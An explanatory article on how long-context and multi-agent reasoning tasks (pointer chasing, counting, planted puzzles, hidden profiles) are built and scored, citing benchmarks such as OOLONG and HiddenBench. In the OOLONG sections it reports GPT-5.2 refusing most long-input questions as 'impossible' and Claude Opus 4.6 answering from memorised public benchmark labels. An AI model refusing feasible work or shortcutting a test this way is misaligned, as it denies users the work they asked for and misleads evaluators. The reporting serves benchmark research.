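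Alice's table from the example above, used on its own, shows how this works.

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Two steps ahead | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Four steps ahead | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Entry 1 points to 6, and entry 6 points to 3, so two steps from entry 1 lead to 3. In the second row, entry 3 points to 2, so four steps lead to 2. Following the original table from 1 to 6, 3, 8 and then 2 gives the same result. For a number of steps that is not a power of two, the workers keep the intermediate rows and combine them. For example, twenty steps are a jump of sixteen followed by a jump of four.

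The number of repetitions grows with log₂ k instead of k, so three repetitions replace eight consecutive lookups, and ten replace 1,024. But each repetition updates the whole table, so following eight steps in a table of 1,048,576 entries takes 3,145,728 lookups instead of eight. If many workers each hold a small part of the table, most lookups also require a 20-bit request and a 20-bit reply, so the three repetitions can require sending about 126 million bits.

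The depth of a question therefore depends partly on how much extra work the solvers can do in parallel. A company with thousands of cheap workers might accept millions of unnecessary lookups to get an answer sooner. This would rarely make sense with human workers.

### One worker with access to everything

A worker who can open any entry in either table can solve the task alone with eight lookups. The two tables together have 2,097,152 entries, so the scope is about 0.0004%. The worker has to remember only one number at a time. Pointer chasing requires the whole input only in the sense that nobody can tell beforehand which entries will matter.

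This limits what an experimenter can conclude from the task. A language model with a search tool can search for an entry, read it and search for the next, even if the table is far too large for its context window. Solving the task this way shows that a group of workers can ask good follow-up questions and pass on the replies accurately, but not that it can combine a large amount of evidence, since no step involves more than one entry. A group may also fail simply because the experimenter did not allow follow-up questions.

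A longer chain can increase the scope, but chains in random tables soon repeat themselves. Fischer and colleagues point out that a walk through two random tables starts repeating after about √n steps. In a single random table of 300 entries, this happens after about 21 steps on average, after which a solver who notices the loop can calculate the answer without further lookups. Generators can avoid early repeats by arranging all the entries in one large loop. Christiano and colleagues' first amplification experiments used permutations, in which no two entries point to the same place. A chain through one large loop can visit every entry, but the solver still needs only the current entry at each step.

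### Pointer chasing inside a language model

Language models are usually transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can take in information from other positions. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed that a model can follow a chain of lookups with far fewer layers than lookups.

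The k-hop induction heads task is pointer chasing in a string of letters. To make one hop, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by a "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The previous "b" is followed by a "c", so two hops lead to that "c".

Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer that solves the task for k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. It uses five layers for eight hops and eleven for a thousand. The construction works much like pointer doubling, since all positions work in parallel and later layers combine short jumps into longer ones.

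They also trained small transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for up to eight and six for all 16, as the formula predicts. The trained models' attention patterns, which show where each position gets its information, closely matched intermediate results of the construction.

Whether a transformer could solve the task with even fewer layers depends on an assumption about parallel computing. Sanford and colleagues compare transformers to networks of machines that exchange messages in rounds, where no machine has enough memory for the whole input. They show that such machines can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. Proving that the machines need many rounds would therefore also prove that the transformer needs many layers.

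The result depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which holds that these machines need a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points each, a simple case of graph connectivity. If it is true, a transformer needs a number of layers at least proportional to log k. The result applies when the model is narrow compared with the number of hops and the chain's length grows as a power of the text's length, up to its square root.

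A model can also write down each intermediate result before looking up the next, as reasoning models do. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer needs to write at least k tokens to do this, unless its width grows with the length of the input. The written steps are then as sequential as the conversation between Alice and Bob.

### Chains in long-context tests

Several tests for language models hide a chain in a long text. One is variable tracking, part of RULER, a collection of long-input tasks that researchers at NVIDIA published in 2024. Lines scattered through the text assign a number to one variable, then that variable's value to a second, the second's to a third, and so on. The model has to list all the variables that end up with the number. If the text contains only one chain, the model can list every variable it sees without following the assignments. Adding chains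 that start from other numbers can prevent this.

In other tests, the text is a long list of key-value pairs made of random strings, and the value in one pair may be the key in another. The model receives one key and has to follow the chain to its end. Because the strings are random, neither general knowledge nor the surrounding text helps it guess the next link.

GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, lists links between randomly named points. In its breadth-first search questions, the model must name the points that lie a certain number of links away from a starting point. A point can have several links, so the model follows many chains at once and merges the results, which gives the task a larger scope than following a single chain. The F1 score combines the share of the model's listed points that are correct with the share of the correct points that it lists.

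Scores on these questions rose quickly. For inputs under 128,000 tokens, AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 77.3% for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and 94% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Longer inputs remained harder. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 45.4% for GPT-5.5, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did even better at 256,000 tokens. Agentpedia, an online guide to AI models, compares it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

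| Model | Breadth-first search, 256,000 tokens | Breadth-first search, 1 million tokens | Parents, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports long-input results for a later model on MRCR v2, a different kind of test in which the model has to reproduce a particular one of eight similar passages from a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% with 512,000 to one million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This score shows that the model can find text reliably in very long inputs, but not that it could follow a chain over the same distance, because the test doesn't contain one.

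The "parents" questions in GraphWalks help separate these two abilities. They ask which points link directly to a given point, so there is no chain to follow. At one million tokens, both Claude models scored at least 15 points higher on them than on breadth-first search. The gap may come from having to follow links over several levels in breadth-first search, or from having to collect and merge more points. The parents questions are not trivial either, because the links can be anywhere in the list and the model has to check all of it.

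## Global counting and other aggregation

Counting the spam in an archive of 10,000 text messages requires reading every message, because each one can change the total. Most entries in a pointer chain task don't affect the answer, but workers following the chain have to wait for one another. Ten workers counting spam can each take a share of the archive, work at the same time, and finish after one report each.

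### Subtotals

If each of the ten workers has 1,000 messages, each subtotal is a number from 0 to 1,000, which takes 10 bits. In general, a worker with m items needs about log₂ m bits, so doubling the items per worker adds only one bit to each report. The aggregator adds up the subtotals without seeing any messages. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, a large group can work in layers, with intermediate aggregators each adding a few subtotals and passing on the result.

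Exactly one worker must count each item. Fixed-length windows often cut a message in two, and then both workers may count it, or neither. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a model to divide long documents among copies of itself and gave it the rule that an item belongs to the worker in whose window it starts. That worker reads past the end of the window until the item is complete.

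### What a worker must pass on

Suppose each of the ten workers has 1,000 different numbers between 1 and 1,000,000, though workers may have numbers in common. The table shows what each worker must report in a single message for the aggregator to always be right.

| Question about all 10,000 numbers | Each worker reports | Bits per worker |
|---|---|---|
| What is their sum? | Its own sum | 30 |
| What is the maximum? | Its own largest number | 20 |
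| Is the count of even numbers odd? (parity) | Whether its own count is odd | 1 |
| Are more than half of them even? (majority) | Its own count of even numbers | 10 |
| How many distinct numbers are there? | The set of its numbers | About 11,400 |
| Which pairs have a given relation? | In general, every number and its position | About 20,000 |

A worker has to be careful even when its report is short. If one worker overlooks a random number, the sum is always wrong and the parity is wrong half the time, but the maximum is wrong only about once in 10,000 cases.

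Distinct numbers are harder to count because the workers' counts can't simply be added. If two workers have 1,000 distinct numbers each, together they may have anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000. To see why a short summary can't fix this, suppose the other nine workers all have only the number x, repeated many times. The correct total is then 1,000 if the first worker has x and 1,001 if not. The first worker has to write its report without knowing x. If it sent the same report for two different sets of numbers, some x would be in one set but not the other, and the aggregator would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Every possible set therefore needs its own report. There are about 2¹¹⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 numbers from a million, so the report needs about 11,400 bits.

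In this example, the aggregator could ask the first worker whether it has x. Follow-up questions help much less when both sides have long lists, as in the earlier example of the two lists of names. The number of bits needed can then be at least proportional to the length of the lists, however many messages the workers exchange.

An estimate requires the workers to send much less data. They can agree on a rule that assigns every possible number a random score between 0 and 1, and each can report its 100 lowest scores. The same number gets the same score everywhere, so the aggregator can discard duplicates. The 100 lowest scores overall are closer to zero when there are more distinct numbers, so the aggregator can use the hundredth-lowest score to estimate the number of distinct numbers to within about 10%. The workers still report only 100 scores each if their lists grow to a million numbers.

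For pairs, the length of the report depends on the relation. In the row of twelve beads, the workers only had to report colour counts to find the number of matching pairs, but to list those pairs they would have to report the colour of every bead. For other relations, workers must report nearly everything even for a yes-or-no answer. If the question is whether any two numbers add up to exactly 1,000,000, any of a worker's numbers could complete a pair, and the worker cannot tell which. The same is true if the question is whether any two witness statements contradict each other.

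OOLONG-Pairs, the quadratic task on which GPT-5 scored 0.1, consists of 20 such questions. Zhang and colleagues built it from the part of the OOLONG benchmark whose entries are short questions of six types, such as questions about places or people. The answer is a list, which they score with F1. If a condition depends only on the types of the two entries, though, the workers need only report each entry's type, which takes three bits, and a program can compare them.

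### Asking workers a different question

Even when a short report is enough, a worker usually cannot determine what to report by answering the original question about its own window. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list.

Suppose one worker has the numbers 2, 9 and 12, another has 3, 7 and 15, and a third has 6, 8 and 10. The second smallest number overall is 3. If each worker reports the second smallest number in its own window, the aggregator receives 9, 7 and 8 and cannot determine the answer. Each worker has to report its two smallest numbers instead, so that the aggregator receives 2, 9, 3, 7, 6 and 8 and can find the 3. In Xu and colleagues' system, a language model called the planner rewrites the question in this way before the workers start.

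Finding the most common item goes wrong in a similar way. One worker might have four red beads and three blue, another four green and three blue, and a third four yellow and three blue. If each reports only its most common colour, nobody mentions blue, although there are nine blue beads and only four of each other colour. A full tally solves the problem when there are few colours, but a tally of every word in a long text can be nearly as long as the text. On the task of finding the most common words, Sandlund's model chose a way of combining reports that lost information, and its score fell from 100% with 10,000 tokens to 18% with 320,000.

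One of Sandlund's training questions is how many sections of a document contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. Suppose a section is split across two workers' windows. The part in the first window has five sentences with a proper noun and two without, and the part in the second has one with and five without. The first worker would count the section, but in total it has six sentences with a proper noun and seven without. The workers therefore have to report both numbers for every section, and only the aggregator can decide which sections count.

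Follow-up questions can greatly reduce the data that workers send to find a median. To find the 5,000th smallest of the 10,000 numbers from a single round of reports, the aggregator needs all of them, since any number could be the median. With follow-up questions, it can instead ask each worker how many of its numbers are 500,000 or lower. If the counts add up to at least 5,000, the median is in the lower half of the range, and otherwise it is in the upper half. Twenty such questions narrow the range to one number, and each worker sends only 200 bits in total.

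Xu and colleagues separate the losses from a badly designed report from the mistakes that workers and aggregators make. They write the group's score, as a fraction of the best possible score, as a product of three factors:

score = task × aggregator × worker

The task factor is the score that an ideal aggregator would reach if every worker filled in its report perfectly. The aggregator factor is the fraction of that score that the real aggregator achieves with the same perfect reports, and the worker factor is the fraction that remains once the workers make mistakes. The group's score is the product of the three, so factors of 1, 0.95 and 0.8 give 0.76. When the task is to find the second smallest number and the instruction is wrong, the task factor is below 1, and better workers cannot raise it. For counting, the task factor is 1, so any loss comes from mistakes by the workers or the aggregator.

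### How small mistakes add up

If a worker labels messages as spam or not spam with 99% accuracy and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it labels all 500 messages in its window correctly is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

The total can still be right, because a missed spam message and an ordinary message wrongly flagged as spam cancel out. If half of the messages are spam, the total is exactly right 18% of the time and typically off by about two. The errors cancel less when spam is rare. With 50 spam messages and 450 ordinary ones, the worker on average wrongly flags 4.5 ordinary messages and misses 0.5 spam messages, so its total tends to be about four too high. If a worker makes only one kind of mistake, its errors don't cancel at all.

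Exact-match scoring, which gives a point for the right number and nothing for any other, treats a total of 251 instead of 250 as a complete failure. In *OOLONG*, a benchmark for counting and similar tasks, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) use a gentler rule for questions with a numerical answer:

score = 0.75^|error|

An answer gets 0.75 points if it is off by one, 0.56 if it is off by two, and 0.06 if it is off by ten. The table shows the scores under both rules for a worker that labels 99% of 500 messages correctly on average.

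| Messages and mistakes | All labels right | Total exactly right | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 spam, 1% of each kind mislabelled | 0.7% | 18% | 0.65 |
| 50 spam, 1% of each kind mislabelled | 0.7% | 3% | 0.38 |
| 250 spam, 2% of spam missed, no other mistakes | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.29 |

Partial credit doesn't remove the effect of length, because the credit depends on the absolute error. With 5,000 messages, half of them spam, the same worker's total is typically off by about seven. That is a smaller percentage of the total than before, yet the average score falls from 0.65 to 0.34. Scores can therefore fall on longer inputs even when relative accuracy stays constant or improves.

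The effect of labeling mistakes also depends on the question. If 300 of the 500 messages are ordinary, a few mistakes will not change which label is more common. But a single mistake flips the parity of the count, so a worker who mislabels 1% of messages gets the parity of 500 labels right only 50.002% of the time, about as good as tossing a coin.

### How OOLONG-synth works

OOLONG-synth, the synthetic part of OOLONG, tests whether a language model can label many short texts and draw conclusions from all the labels together. A second part, OOLONG-real, contains questions about transcripts of role-playing games.

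Bertsch and colleagues started from ten existing datasets in which each text already has one label from a set of two to ten. The datasets cover spam detection, news topics, film reviews and pairs of sentences where the first may imply or contradict the second. The researchers chose tasks that they found easy themselves, so that a low score would reflect trouble with the long input rather than with individual texts. Two datasets are for development and eight for testing.

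A wrong label in the source data would affect every question that depends on it, so Bertsch and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label every text and removed those where both disagreed with the given label. This removed between 0 and 0.635% of each dataset. Many of the removed texts were clearly mislabeled, such as an app review that read only "Kill Me" and was labeled positive, while others were just difficult. A wrong label survives this check if either model agrees with it. If even one label in a thousand were wrong, a count of 2,200 messages would include about two mistakes, so the official answers to the longest questions may be slightly off.

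The generator then assembles an input of a chosen length, from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. It first draws random proportions for the labels, so a model cannot guess the answer from how common spam usually is. It picks texts to match those proportions and gives each a date and a user ID, but leaves out the label. A spam-detection item takes 57 tokens on average, so an input of 8,000 tokens holds about 140 messages and one of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,200. Film reviews are much longer, so only about 330 fit into 128,000 tokens. The generator makes two inputs per dataset at each length and asks 25 questions about each input, which gives 400 test questions per length.

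There are three kinds of questions.

- Counting questions concern the labels in the whole input, such as which is the most common or how many texts have a certain label.
- User questions add a condition on the user IDs, such as which of two users sent more spam.
- Timeline questions involve dates. One asks for the first month in which one label was more common than another, and another asks for the number of months in which a label was the most common of all.

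Some questions don't require labelling. For example, a model can find the user with the most messages from the IDs alone. Answers that are labels, users, dates or comparisons must match exactly, and only numerical answers can receive partial credit.

Because many questions have only a few possible answers, Bertsch and colleagues also calculated a baseline score for guessing. The guess is chosen at random from the valid labels, users or dates. For numerical answers, it is the number of texts divided by the number of labels. In Sandlund's newly generated version of the benchmark, this baseline is 22.6% at 10,000 tokens and 16.1% at 320,000.

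### Scores of models working alone

All the models scored lower on longer inputs, except a few that were already scoring near or below chance. The table shows percentage scores for six of the twenty models Bertsch and colleagues tested.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
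| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

The models' labeling mistakes explain little of this decline. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer inputs. The models still had trouble finding the relevant entries and adding them up. Timeline questions were the hardest, and the gap between strong and weak models was far larger when the answer was a date than when it was a label.

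The scoring rule may account for part of the decline, since a 5% miscount lowers the score by a quarter of a point when the correct count is 20 and by nearly a full point when it is 400. The rule cannot explain why models also failed to give any answer.

### Running out of output

Many of the lowest scores come from models that did not finish the task. A reasoning model can write only a limited number of tokens before it must answer, and labelling thousands of texts one by one can use up that limit. If a model writes 30 tokens about each of the roughly 4,400 messages in a 256,000-token input, it writes 132,000 tokens before it starts to count.

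DeepSeek-R1 scored below the random baseline for this reason. Bertsch and colleagues had another model classify 2,400 of its reasoning traces and found that 56.3% contained no answer, 75.7% stopped in the middle of a sentence, and 26.6% included debate about whether the task was possible at all. In one trace, it was working through 21 pairs of sentences one at a time when it ran out of tokens on the twentieth. DeepSeek-R1 apparently labeled every text before working out which ones the question was about, which wastes most of the effort if the question concerns only two users. On OOLONG-real, where far less of the text matters, it did better than o4-mini and GPT-5 nano.

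Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, although these inputs filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro left 45% unanswered at that length but only 11.8% at 512,000 tokens, a drop that Bertsch and colleagues could not explain. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, scored zero at every length even though it could write up to 256,000 tokens.

GPT-5.2 refused most of the questions at 256,000 tokens, often describing the task as impossible. It attempted only 32% of them, compared with 83% for the older GPT-5. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5.2 was right 52.8% of the time and GPT-5 44.5%. Over all questions, GPT-5.2 answered about 17% correctly and GPT-5 about 37%. GPT-5.2 scored lower overall mainly because it attempted fewer questions, so the overall scores alone are not good evidence that it is worse at counting.

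Raising GPT-5 nano's reasoning setting improved its scores on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models should sometimes be less careful, for example by checking their work less often, so that they finish within the limit.

### More recent results

In October 2026, Sandlund reported results for GPT-5.4, which read the whole document in one call.

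| Tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG-synth | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |

The OOLONG-synth scores come from only 30 questions per length, so each has a standard error of up to 9 points. The small rise at 160,000 tokens is not meaningful, but the difference from RULER is too large and consistent to be chance. Eight of RULER's thirteen tasks only require the model to find planted sentences. *ATLAS* uses OOLONG-synth in place of RULER's aggregation tasks because the leading models had become too good at those tasks to be distinguished by their scores. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

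In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the part of OOLONG-synth with six types of questions, using inputs of up to a million tokens. Working alone, the model scored below 20% on the longest inputs. When it worked as a coding agent, Ehrlich and Blackman noticed that it sometimes recognised the public dataset behind the benchmark. In one case, it wrote that it had matched all 3,182 questions in the input to their published labels, and it took the count of 521 from those labels. Such a shortcut can give the right answer without using the information that the task was meant to require. They excluded these cases from the agents' results, but they could not check whether the model working alone had done the same, because they had no reasoning traces for it. The shortcut remains possible whenever a generator only reshuffles public texts, even if the combinations are new.

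Models score low on OOLONG-synth even though the task can be split into smaller parts. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could have a model label one text at a time, and the program could then count the labels. They defend the test by arguing that ordinary users upload a large file and ask about it without dividing it up first. Dividing the work does help. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59.2% when it read everything at once and 81.4% when it could hand parts of the work to other agents.

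## Puzzles with planted dependencies

The generators for pointer tables and counting questions create the material first and then calculate the answer with a short program. For harder puzzles, calculating the answer could take too long, so a generator can instead choose a solution first and build the puzzle around it. Researchers call this a planted solution.

Suppose a school has to fit 60 exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, ways to assign the exams, and computer scientists know of no method that quickly solves every puzzle of this kind. But a generator can assign each exam to a random slot and then invent students whose exams are all in different slots. The generator then has a valid timetable even if the puzzle is hard to solve. Researchers can also plant a flaw in a real document, such as a contradiction in a contract.

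Planting a solution guarantees only that it fits the clues. The generator still has to check that no other solution fits and that every clue is necessary.

### A puzzle for three workers

A courier makes four stops: a bakery, a clinic, a museum and a school. The generator picks one of the 24 possible orders: museum, bakery, school, clinic. It then writes three true statements about this order and gives one to each worker.

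- Ana: The bakery is the next stop after the museum.
- Ben: The school comes before the clinic.
- Chen: The school is not the first stop.

The table shows how many orders fit each combination of clues.

| Clues known | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Ana's | 6 |
| Ben's | 12 |
| Chen's | 18 |
| Ana's and Ben's | 3 |
| Ana's and Chen's | 4 |
| Ben's and Chen's | 6 |
| All three | 1 |

Only one order fits all three clues. If any one clue is removed, at least three orders remain, so every clue is necessary and no two workers can deduce the correct order. Ana and Ben can still guess it one time in three.

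If workers hold several clues each, the generator should delete one clue at a time and recount the solutions. If every deletion leaves at least two solutions, the group needs every worker, because leaving out a worker removes at least one clue. If Ana also learns that the clinic is the last stop, the solution is still unique, but Ana and Chen can find it without Ben. The deletion test detects this because deleting Ben's clue leaves only one possible order.

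A program can easily list all 24 orders of four stops. Twenty stops have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which is too many to list. Instead, a constraint solver, a program that rules out large groups of impossible solutions at once, can search for a solution that differs from the planted one. If it proves that none exists, the planted solution is unique.

As in the majority task, the workers have to exchange what they know and not just their conclusions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an extreme example. One AI agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever connector it sees, so they learn nothing by exchanging these estimates and need to exchange the connector types to settle the question. In an experiment with 60 pairs of orders and products,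 combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications to a language model gave all 60.

### Telling one ring from two

Each clue in the courier puzzle narrows down the possibilities on its own. In harder puzzles, a worker learns nothing before seeing a large part of the input. Graph connectivity can be such a puzzle. A graph is a set of points joined by links, and the task is to determine whether a route along the links leads from one given point to another.

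Random graphs are a poor test of whether a model can find a route between two points. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, trained a transformer to judge whether two points were connected in graphs with 24 points and 24 random one-way links. It reached about 80% accuracy, recognising every connected pair but only about 60% of the unconnected ones. In almost every case where it answered "not connected", either no link left the starting point or no link entered the destination. Checking only for this gives the right answer about 82% of the time, without looking for a route. When tested on graphs made of rings, where every point has one link in and one link out, the model always answered "connected" and was right half the time.

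Abbe and colleagues designed the cycle task to rule out this shortcut. Half of the graphs are a single ring of 2n points, and the two points in question lie n links apart. The other half are two separate rings of n points, with one of the two points in each ring. Anyone who follows fewer than n links from any point sees the same simple chain in both cases.

A worker must see at least n links to tell whether the graph is one ring or two. If two people start at the two given points and walk along the links at the same pace, then after n steps they have either returned to their own starting points (two rings) or reached each other's (one ring). Each step uses two links, one per person. Swapping the destinations of these two links would make the walkers change places, turning two rings into one or one ring into two. A worker who has seen neither link of some step therefore cannot tell the two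 cases apart, so the worker must see at least one link from each of the n steps.

Even n links are rarely enough. For 24 points there are 12 steps, and a worker given a random half of the links has exactly one from each step in only 4,096 of 2,704,156 selections. Such a worker is right at most 50.08% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who reads half of a long bit string in the majority task. If three workers hold eight links each, none can do better than guessing, and two who pool their links are right at most 58.6% of the time.

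Abbe and colleagues measure this property with the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a tally of how often each token occurs in the whole input, provides a useful amount of information about the answer. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P; Y) = n^(−O(1))

where X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the tally and Y for the answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side means that the information may shrink as the input length n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n. The cycle task has a globality degree of at least n, where n is the size of the smaller rings.

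The tally makes this measure different from the number of items the answer depends on. The parity of a whole bit string depends on every bit, but a tally of the 1s determines it, so its globality degree is low. The parity of k particular bits has a globality degree of k if k is at most half the length of the string.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved one case of the "only if" half, for a version with either one ring or three and an idealised form of training. The conjecture is compatible with Sanford and colleagues' construction for following chains in few layers, because the construction shows that suitable weights exist, while the conjecture concerns whether training finds them.

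In the experiments, the amount of training needed rose roughly exponentially with n. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7, a graph of only 14 points, after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each. With smaller rings mixed into the training data, the model began to learn n = 7 within 30,000 steps. Training the model to write down each point as it moved along the ring made the task easy, because each step then depends on only a few tokens.

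A model that had learned to write out walks of six steps failed on walks of twelve. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by letting the model see only the question and its latest step, so that it learned how to take one step rather than how to write a walk of a certain length.

Later work traces part of the difficulty to the training examples. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The models labelled nearly all new random graphs perfectly, but almost no graphs made of two separate chains of ten. They also proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can reliably handle distances of up to 3ᴸ links and no more. Two layers can therefore handle nine links, the length of each chain, so the models had enough layers for these graphs.

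The models had learned to judge whether points were connected by how many links each point has, instead of following the links. Ye and colleagues showed that models tended to learn this shortcut when the training graphs included distances beyond their limit. When such graphs were removed, the models learned to follow the links. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on separate chains.

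These experiments all used models trained from scratch on a single task. A general-purpose model that writes out its reasoning can start at one point and follow the ring, as in pointer chasing. The limits for workers who each hold only some of the links apply no matter how capable the workers are.

### Hidden profiles

Social psychologists plant dependencies in the evidence a group uses to make a decision. In a task called a hidden profile, the information that every member has favours the wrong option, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling what each member alone knows.

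In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. In one version, they divided the favorable information about candidate A and the unfavorable information about candidate B among the members.

| Information | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
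| Full profile | 8 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 4 negative |
| Each member's share | 2 positive, 4 negative | 4 positive, 1 negative | 1 positive, 1 negative |

When all members had read the full profiles, groups chose candidate A 83% of the time. When the information was divided among members, groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred beforehand, even though together they had enough information to see that A was better. Discussion mostly left the members' distorted views of the candidates unchanged.

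Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

The right answer has a weaker basis in a hidden profile than in the ring puzzle. Stasser and Titus call A the best candidate only in the sense that most of the available information favours A. Someone who cares a lot about one of A's four negative points could reasonably disagree.

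*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City and East Town are well prepared and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The group has to combine these facts in pairs to rule out the bridge and the tunnel and choose North Hill, which is still accessible by road.

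Li and colleagues wrote three tasks, adapted five from studies with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 generated tasks on which single GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share. This filter is an empirical version of the checks in the courier puzzle, but it shows only that GPT-4.1 usually fails without the other agents' facts.

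Across 15 models, groups with divided information answered correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group result was 67.1%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing at random would give 32.6%, since 59 of the tasks have three options and six have four, so the average group did no better than chance. Discussion did help, because agents scored well below chance beforehand, when each knew only the misleading shared facts and its own share of the divided ones.

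Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. The participants' accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 tasks to find out where the groups went wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

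| Type of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Each agent shares one or two facts per round and gives a reason against the leading option | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent first reveals all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they rarely mentioned them. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In its HiddenBench discussions, agents stated only 1.7% of the private facts in full, by a strict text-matching count. The model chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading the whole discussion and 35.9% after reading none of it.

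*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) added a controller that decides after each message who should speak next and what to ask them for, such as a fact nobody has mentioned yet, without seeing the agents' private facts. Average accuracy across 12 models on HiddenBench tasks was 26% when agents took turns in a fixed order and 83% with a controller that followed simple rules. DeepSeek-v4-Pro went from 43.1% to 100%, above the 95.4% it scored when given all the facts without any discussion. A low score on HiddenBench therefore reflects how the discussion is organised at least as much as the model's limits.

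### Faults in planted puzzles and how to find them

A puzzle may have several valid solutions. If Chen's clue were that the school is not the last stop, three orders would fit all the clues, and a group that answered school, museum, bakery, clinic would be marked wrong despite making no mistake. In the exam puzzle, the three slots are interchangeable, so any valid timetable that uses all of them can be rearranged into five others. An experimenter can detect extra solutions by searching for a second one. If a puzzle has many, it is simpler to accept any answer that satisfies the clues. A program can check an answer quickly even when the puzzle is hard to solve.

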